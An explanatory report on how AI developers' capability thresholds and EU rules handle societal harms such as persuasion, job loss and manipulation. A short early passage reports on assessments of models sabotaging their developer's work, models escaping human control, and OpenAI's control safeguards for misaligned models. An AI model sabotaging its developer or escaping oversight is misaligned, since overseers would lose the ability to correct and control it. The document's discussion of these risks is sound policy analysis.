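Even when there is no bad request to block, developers can change how a model handles acceptable ones. Google's tutor in Sierra Leone mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave direct solutions. Developers can also train models to give more varied answers. Such measures could apply to every user without blocking anyone's requests. But these are product design choices, and a company that finds no dangerous ability has no duty under its thresholds to make them.

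### Thresholds that do not depend on misuse

Capability thresholds can address misaligned models, which cause harm on their own initiative, as well as people who use AI to do harm. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for a misaligned model, including restricting what it can access and having people and other AI systems check its actions. OpenAI requires these safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level for cyberattacks. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cyberattacks are the only main category that triggers them.

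Anthropic also assesses the risk that its models will sabotage the company's own work. In February 2026 it published a report on this risk for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold that would have required a formal case about misalignment. The company conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The EU code and SB 53 also cover models that escape human control. None of these dangers requires a malicious user, but they are not harms from AI that works as intended, because a model that sabotages its developer or escapes human control is not doing what the developer intended.

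Thresholds for automated AI research come closer to covering harm from AI that works as intended. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that the company can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Such a model would be doing what OpenAI wanted, for well-meaning researchers. The danger is that new capabilities would appear faster than anyone could learn to oversee them.

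Thresholds can therefore cover harm from intended operation, at least when it could end in catastrophe. But the safeguards address only the catastrophic danger. At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI must meet its standard for security controls, which protect assets such as the model itself from theft. A model that can do the work of a mid-career engineer also gives companies a reason to hire fewer engineers, and the framework does not require OpenAI to address that effect.

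OpenAI has since published *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", so that people keep their freedom and control over their future. This limit comes closer to addressing the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than a threshold for pathogens does. However, the proposal is a starting point for shared standards, and the *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold based on it.

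### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion is a useful test of what thresholds can cover, because it can harm people suddenly or gradually, with or without malice. A government could use AI to spread lies before an election. Thousands of charities, shops and campaigners could also use it to make honest appeals that together leave people with less control over what they believe and buy.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had thresholds for persuasion. The company removed them in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not meet its conditions for severe harm, and it argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. It also supported laws and technical standards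 for recording where content came from.

This reasoning is partly sound, since no developer can decide alone how much persuasion a society should tolerate. But restrictions on political campaigning do not affect a shop that uses a chatbot to sell more, and investigators looking for misuse have no reason to examine a charity. Moving persuasion out of the framework also meant a very persuasive model would no longer trigger a formal review before release.

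In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, aimed at models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy from October 2024 to May 2026 lists no threshold for persuasion.

OpenAI restored harmful manipulation to its published list of risks in May 2026 because the EU code includes it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The company sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

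Researchers can roughly measure persuasive ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments on influence, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. A threshold would also need an estimate of how much ability leads to severe harm, which a comparison with human writers cannot provide.

The harm also depends on how many people a model reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign uses a very persuasive chatbot to talk to 2% of voters and moves them by 20 percentage points, which shifts average opinion by 0.4 points. If half of all voters used a chatbot with a slight slant that moved them by 1 point, average opinion would shift by 0.5 points. The slanted chatbot would score far lower on a test of persuasive ability but shift average opinion slightly more.

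### How thresholds compare with experts' priorities

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, both if organisations and governments carried on as usual and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10% even with precautions:

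| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with precautions | Do company thresholds cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% | Mostly |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Largely |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No |
| Concentration of power | 11% | No, except where it follows from a danger they do cover |

By this measure, company thresholds miss most of the dangers that would remain after sensible precautions. They also barely cover some of the experts' other concerns. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the concentration of power, and 22% the loss of a shared sense of reality.

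The percentages deserve less weight than the pattern, and the one-point differences in the table are not meaningful. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and most rated severity only in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

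The definition of catastrophe also makes different risks hard to compare. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If a million workers each lost $20,000 a year, their losses would reach $100 billion in five years. Few people would consider this as bad as a million deaths. An 11% chance of catastrophe from unemployment therefore doesn't show that unemployment deserves the same kind of safeguard as a pandemic.

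The experts' ratings also partly support leaving some harms out of catastrophe frameworks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth in severity. A gradual loss of skill may matter a great deal without being a catastrophe.

### Whether developers should do more

The main defence of thresholds is that developers built them for catastrophes. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, so a company has to prevent the harm, even at great expense. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it expanded in 2026 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. By contrast, governments can respond to lost wages after the losses begin, although the response may be late or inadequate. OpenAI set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get enough attention, and a framework that covered every social harm might be too vague to stop anything.

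Competition further weakens the case for restraint by one company. Even for catastrophic risks, OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A developer that held back a model to protect claims clerks would face the same pressure and achieve less, because insurers could use a competitor's model.

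Developers also cannot set labour policy. Saeri and colleagues argue that dangers from market structure and the distribution of wealth are matters for competition policy and labour protections, not for developers' safety teams. But the experts rated developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks. Even if a company should not decide how many clerks a country needs, it can still owe the government good information about how its models are affecting clerks.

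Some companies already publish such information. Anthropic, for example, has an index of how people use Claude. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. It resembles a test for dangerous capabilities, since experts set the tasks and a higher score means the model can do more of what people do. But OpenAI presents a high score as progress, and the score does not show whether employers will replace anyone.

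None of the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set depends on employment, wages or skills, so no result from either source obliges the company to do anything under them. SB 53 creates no such duty either. The EU code comes closest, because a company that identified job losses as a systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk. But the code sets no level of job losses at which a company must identify them as a systemic risk, so the company could keep publishing the data without changing what it does.

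## Ways to assess and reduce harm at the level of society

A developer's data on job losses would be more useful if someone outside the company could compare them with what is happening to workers and had the power to respond. This requires assessing a pattern of use across a whole population rather than a single system.

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know how insurance claims software affects young clerks. It needs a baseline, such as the number of young clerks insurers employed before they bought the software. It also needs a measure of adoption, an outcome to track, and a comparison group to show what would have happened without the software. Somebody must also have the authority to act on the answer.

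Suppose two groups of regions each start with 1,000 young clerks. Over three years, the share of insurers using the software rises from 5% to 60% in one group and from 5% to 15% in the other. The number of young clerks falls by 18%, to 820, in the high-adoption group and by 6%, to 940, in the low-adoption group. The difference, 12 percentage points, is a better estimate of the effect of the extra adoption than the full 18%, which a ministry might blame on the software if it looked only at the high-adoption regions.

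Even that estimate may be too high. Some clerks may have moved from high-adoption to low-adoption regions and filled jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. If 30 did so, the low-adoption regions would have had 910 clerks without them, and the gap would be only 9 points. Once every insurer uses the software, there will be no comparison group, so the ministry has to start collecting data while adoption is still uneven.

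### Impact assessments before deployment

In an impact assessment, an organisation predicts how a system will affect people before using it. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private companies, such as a coffee chain, would normally be exempt.

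In a fundamental rights impact assessment, the deployer of an AI system describes how it will use the system, whom this is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the deployer must do this before deployment, update the answers if they go out of date, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the EU AI Act. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers to try it on their own systems.

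The duty to carry out rights assessments starts on 2 December 2027, 16 months after most of the Act began to apply, so nobody can say yet how well they work. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

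Assessments written separately can miss harm that arises when many organizations use the same program. Suppose 40 town councils use one program to screen applicants for public housing, and it wrongly refuses 1% of them. Each council might reasonably write that a family it refuses by mistake can apply in the next town. But the program would make the same mistake there, and the family would be refused in all 40 towns. The regulator could spot this if all the councils identified the program in the same way and someone had the job of comparing their assessments. This would take little extra work, since the assessments will already be in one place.

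### Systemic-risk duties for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers much more of the population. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines covered by these rules.

According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these companies must identify and reduce systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. The Act's examples include illegal content and harmful effects on human rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. These duties can therefore cover harm from an algorithm that works as intended and whose users mean well. Companies must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide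 annual turnover.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a smaller model built into hospitals and courts could do more damage than a huge one that few people use. Hacker and colleagues would instead look at the scale of the harm, whether people can reverse it, how unpredictably it spreads, and whether it is collective, meaning that it exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer, as when an institution stops working.

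The DSA has produced a lot of documentation and some penalties. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that generative AI now appears throughout companies' risk assessments, whereas most companies had treated it as an emerging threat in 2025. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and the online marketplace AliExpress reported that AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones. These admissions are useful, but Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

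TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It is unclear what share of all AI-generated videos on TikTok this was. Without that share, an increase next year could mean either that TikTok had become better at detecting AI-generated videos or that people were posting more of them.

Audits can at least expose a disagreement. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But an auditor can't make a company change, so the result depends on the Commission.

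In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risks from illegal products on its site, according to RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026). In October it accepted Temu's corrective plan. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse its own platform's risks, use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. The company has four months to produce an interim assessment. The Commission also provisionally found that Temu had not done enough to reduce the risks, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

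This approach suits diffuse harms, because the Commission can penalise a company for not looking for harm properly without first proving how many people it hurt. But a case about the quality of public debate would be much harder than the Temu case, which was about illegal products that an investigator can order and inspect. The DSA has no single definition of systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who worry that political pressure and negotiation with platforms will determine what counts as one. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that computer scientists, sociologists and lawyers can each model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways.

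The Act's examples do not include jobs. Each company examines only its own service, so all of them can miss harm that comes from many services together, much as the 40 councils miss it.

### Incident reports

Incident databases record harm that someone has already noticed. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 reports involving generative AI from two public databases, including the one CSET used. They recorded up to two kinds of harm per incident, the people affected, and what contributed to the harm.

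Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, whereas earlier work on AI of all kinds had found that most incidents harmed the user. The largest category covered impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, and all but one of those cases harmed someone other than the user. Li and colleagues conclude that people can benefit from generative AI while others bear most of the risk, which is an externality.

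Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, whereas failure was the most common mechanism in the CSET study of AI in general. Another 80 involved "undisclosed or unwelcome use", in which someone used AI where others expected human work. Many of these cases are close to harm from AI that works as intended, such as when a company replaces an artist's illustrations with generated ones.

The slow harms that economists and psychologists study hardly appear in the data:

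| Harm | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
| Flooding places meant for human work, such as magazine submissions | 26 |
| Loss of creativity or critical thinking | 19 |
| Less trust in public information | 6 |
| Over-reliance on AI | 1 |
| Job loss | 1 |

Job loss appears only once in Li and colleagues' counts, although Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs blamed on AI. Li and colleagues explain that both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden", so they are unlikely to include harm that builds up over months or years. The researchers also chose not to speculate about long-term effects. For example, when a company copied an artist's work without permission, they counted the loss of her rights but not any loss of livelihood to the resulting model. Where a report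 did not say how much harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome, so the counts include some unconfirmed harms.

The 26 cases of flooding show how slow harm can enter an incident database. Machine-written stories built up gradually in magazines' inboxes, and the problem became an incident when editors closed their submission pages. Slow harm may be well advanced by the time it forces someone to do something visible and can be recorded.

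### Monitoring employment

Public statistics can show changes that no individual would report. Payroll records already show that fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and governments could publish such figures regularly, by age and occupation. These figures would show how large a change was and when it began, but not what caused it. For example, people disagree about whether the decline in hiring young workers is due to AI, interest rates or remote work.

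In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. The number of people not replaced matters most for beginners, since a company can shrink its junior staff for years without laying anyone off.

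Job cuts made "because of AI" are hard to count. A company that cuts 100 jobs after a bad year, while also introducing a chatbot, may not know how many it would have cut without the chatbot. As with layoff announcements, it may blame AI to please investors, but it has a reason to report no such cuts if a high number might bring a tax or bad publicity. The reported totals could therefore change just because these incentives changed.

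It would probably be more useful to ask companies for facts they know, such as when they introduced a system, which jobs use it, and how many people of each age they employ in those jobs. Researchers could then compare early adopters with late ones. No record of adoption existed for German petrol stations, so Assad and colleagues had to use sudden changes in pricing to guess which ones had bought pricing software. Even with better records, early adopters may differ from late ones in other ways, so the system might not be the cause of differences between them. Reporting would also burden small firms, and companies would want the details kept confidential.

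### Who is responsible when everyone contributes a little

Even with perfect data on a harm, it might be unclear who should pay for it. In the earlier example of 50 insurers, each one that buys the software dismisses 100 of its 200 clerks, and a tenth of the remaining jobs become vacant each year. If nine insurers buy it, 900 dismissed clerks compete for about 910 vacancies, so in principle they could all find work. If all 50 buy it, 5,000 clerks compete for 500 vacancies, and 4,500 are left without a job.

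Dividing the harm equally makes each insurer responsible for 90 jobless clerks. If one insurer had not bought the AI system, it would have dismissed 100 fewer people and had 10 more vacancies, leaving 110 fewer clerks without work. By that measure, the 50 insurers are together responsible for 5,500 jobless clerks, 1,000 more than there are. Any of the first nine buyers could also truthfully say that its purchase left nobody jobless at the time. Each of these answers is defensible, and every insurer acted lawfully.

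Liability law is poorly suited to this kind of harm. A claimant must normally show that the defendant did something wrong and that the loss would not have happened otherwise. Courts have sometimes relaxed the second requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by the drug DES sue several manufacturers, each for its share of the market, because she could not prove which one had made the pills her mother took. A court could divide the clerks' losses among the insurers in the same way, but the clerks would still have to show wrongdoing. The DES makers had allegedly sold a dangerous drug, while the insurers only bought good software. Liability suits cases where the deployer broke a specific duty, such as giving workers notice of their shifts.

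With a tax, nobody has to trace a particular clerk's loss to a particular insurer. The government needs only an estimate of the average harm per automated job, though this estimate may be wrong, as the economics of an automation tax showed. A tax also doesn't help the clerk unless the government spends the money on her.

Through collective bargaining, clerks can object to a plan because they expect it to hurt them, without having to prove that it will. They also often know the work better than a regulator does. If they bargain with all 50 insurers together, no insurer has to fear that its rivals will undercut it. But their power depends on the insurers still needing them, and the software reduces that need. A union also has little reason to put the interests of people who have never worked in the industry ahead of those of its members.

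Public insurance can pay people without establishing who is responsible for their loss. A clerk who qualifies for wage insurance gets part of her lost pay whether AI, interest rates or bad management caused her to lose her job, so weak evidence about causes matters much less. But an employer can dismiss people and leave taxpayers to cover the cost. The United States partly corrects for this by charging employers higher unemployment insurance taxes if their former workers claim more. Wage insurance also leaves out most graduates who never got a first job, because they usually have no earnings to insure.

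| Instrument | What someone has to establish | Who pays | Who may get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | That a defendant's wrongdoing caused the loss | The defendant | People harmed by lawful conduct |
| Taxation | The average harm per automated job | Firms that automate | Displaced workers, unless the government spends the revenue on them |
| Collective bargaining | Nothing, but workers need leverage | Employers covered by the agreement | People the industry never hired |
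| Public insurance | That a person lost income | Taxpayers or contributors | People with no earnings record |

All four remedies work best for lost income. None obviously helps a witness when people no longer believe her genuine video, and technical remedies, such as provenance records, are more promising for her.

### Resilience or slower deployment

Governments can also help society absorb change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society needs protection that does not depend on developers training every model well or keeping it from people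 who would misuse it.

Kapoor and colleagues argue partly against people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials may become the bottleneck. They would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, rather than be reassured that change will be slow. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. If they are right, each year of delay leads to more road deaths.

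The case for slowing the roll-out of AI rests on how long reform takes. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Craig Scott (2026) calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and links it to efforts to slow the roll-out of increasingly unsafe models so that regulation can catch up. Scott is mainly concerned with dangerous models, but the argument also applies to safe ones. More than 11 years passed between the newspaper story about Jannette Navarro's shifts and New York City's settlement with Starbucks. By contrast, written proposals on Freelancer.com lost most of their value as evidence within about a year of the new writing tool's introduction.

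Both sides can cite the AI Act's timetable in their favour. When the standards were late, EU lawmakers postponed the rules, but companies could keep deploying the systems. Someone who favours slower deployment would say that lawmakers should have delayed the systems instead. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that such a slow standards process is the kind of institution that needs reform.

Slowing the development of new models would reduce these harms less than slowing the deployment of existing ones. Even if every developer stopped training models tomorrow, insurers could keep replacing clerks with the software they already have. Slowing down also helps more when a harm comes from the speed of change than when it comes from the end result. A slower transition gives a displaced clerk longer to retrain and a university longer to redesign its exams. But if everyone eventually writes with similar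 chatbots, their stories may become just as alike whether the transition takes five years or 20, unless someone uses the extra time to improve the chatbots.

Resilience also has a weakness, because it depends on the same slow-moving organisations that Kapoor and colleagues expect to hold back AI's effects. They are right that most effects need organisations to change, but some harms do not. A student can stop practising, or an applicant can send a generated letter, without waiting for an institution to adapt. Slower deployment seems most justified for such fast-moving uses, and where an organisation controls the point of entry, as a school or an archive does.

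### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs $2 billion a year and would fully prevent a suspected harm that would cost $10 billion a year. Officials will know in a year whether the harm is real. Acting now is worthwhile if they think the harm is more than 20% likely to be real, because 20% of $10 billion is $2 billion.

The case for acting early is much stronger if a year of harm has lasting effects. For example, a beginner who misses her first job may earn less for years. Suppose each year of inaction does $10 billion of damage in each of the next five years, or $50 billion in total. Acting is then worthwhile if the chance that the harm is real is above 4%. But laws can also be hard to undo. If the government cannot repeal the measure for five years, even if the harm turns out not to exist, a mistake costs $10 billion instead of $2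 billion, and the chance has to be above about 17%.

Acting too soon and waiting too long are both realistic mistakes. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on AI images, which had seemed an obvious remedy for misleading media, also made people doubt true claims. Waiting takes time and can also make harm harder to measure, because the firms that have not yet adopted a system are the comparison group, and that group shrinks as more firms adopt it.

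A government that waits a year for proof that AI is causing a harm may still not have it, and the harm may grow in the meantime. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the gap in young people's employment widened, while some of the best evidence that AI was responsible became less robust.

It makes sense to begin with measures that are easy to reverse or useful whatever is causing the harm, such as collecting adoption data and trying out wage insurance. A government could also decide in advance when it would do more. For example, it could extend wage insurance automatically if young people's employment in exposed occupations stayed 10% below that in other occupations for two years, and end the extension if the gap closed. This rule would work like a developer's capability threshold, except that harm to people would trigger it, rather than a model's abilities.
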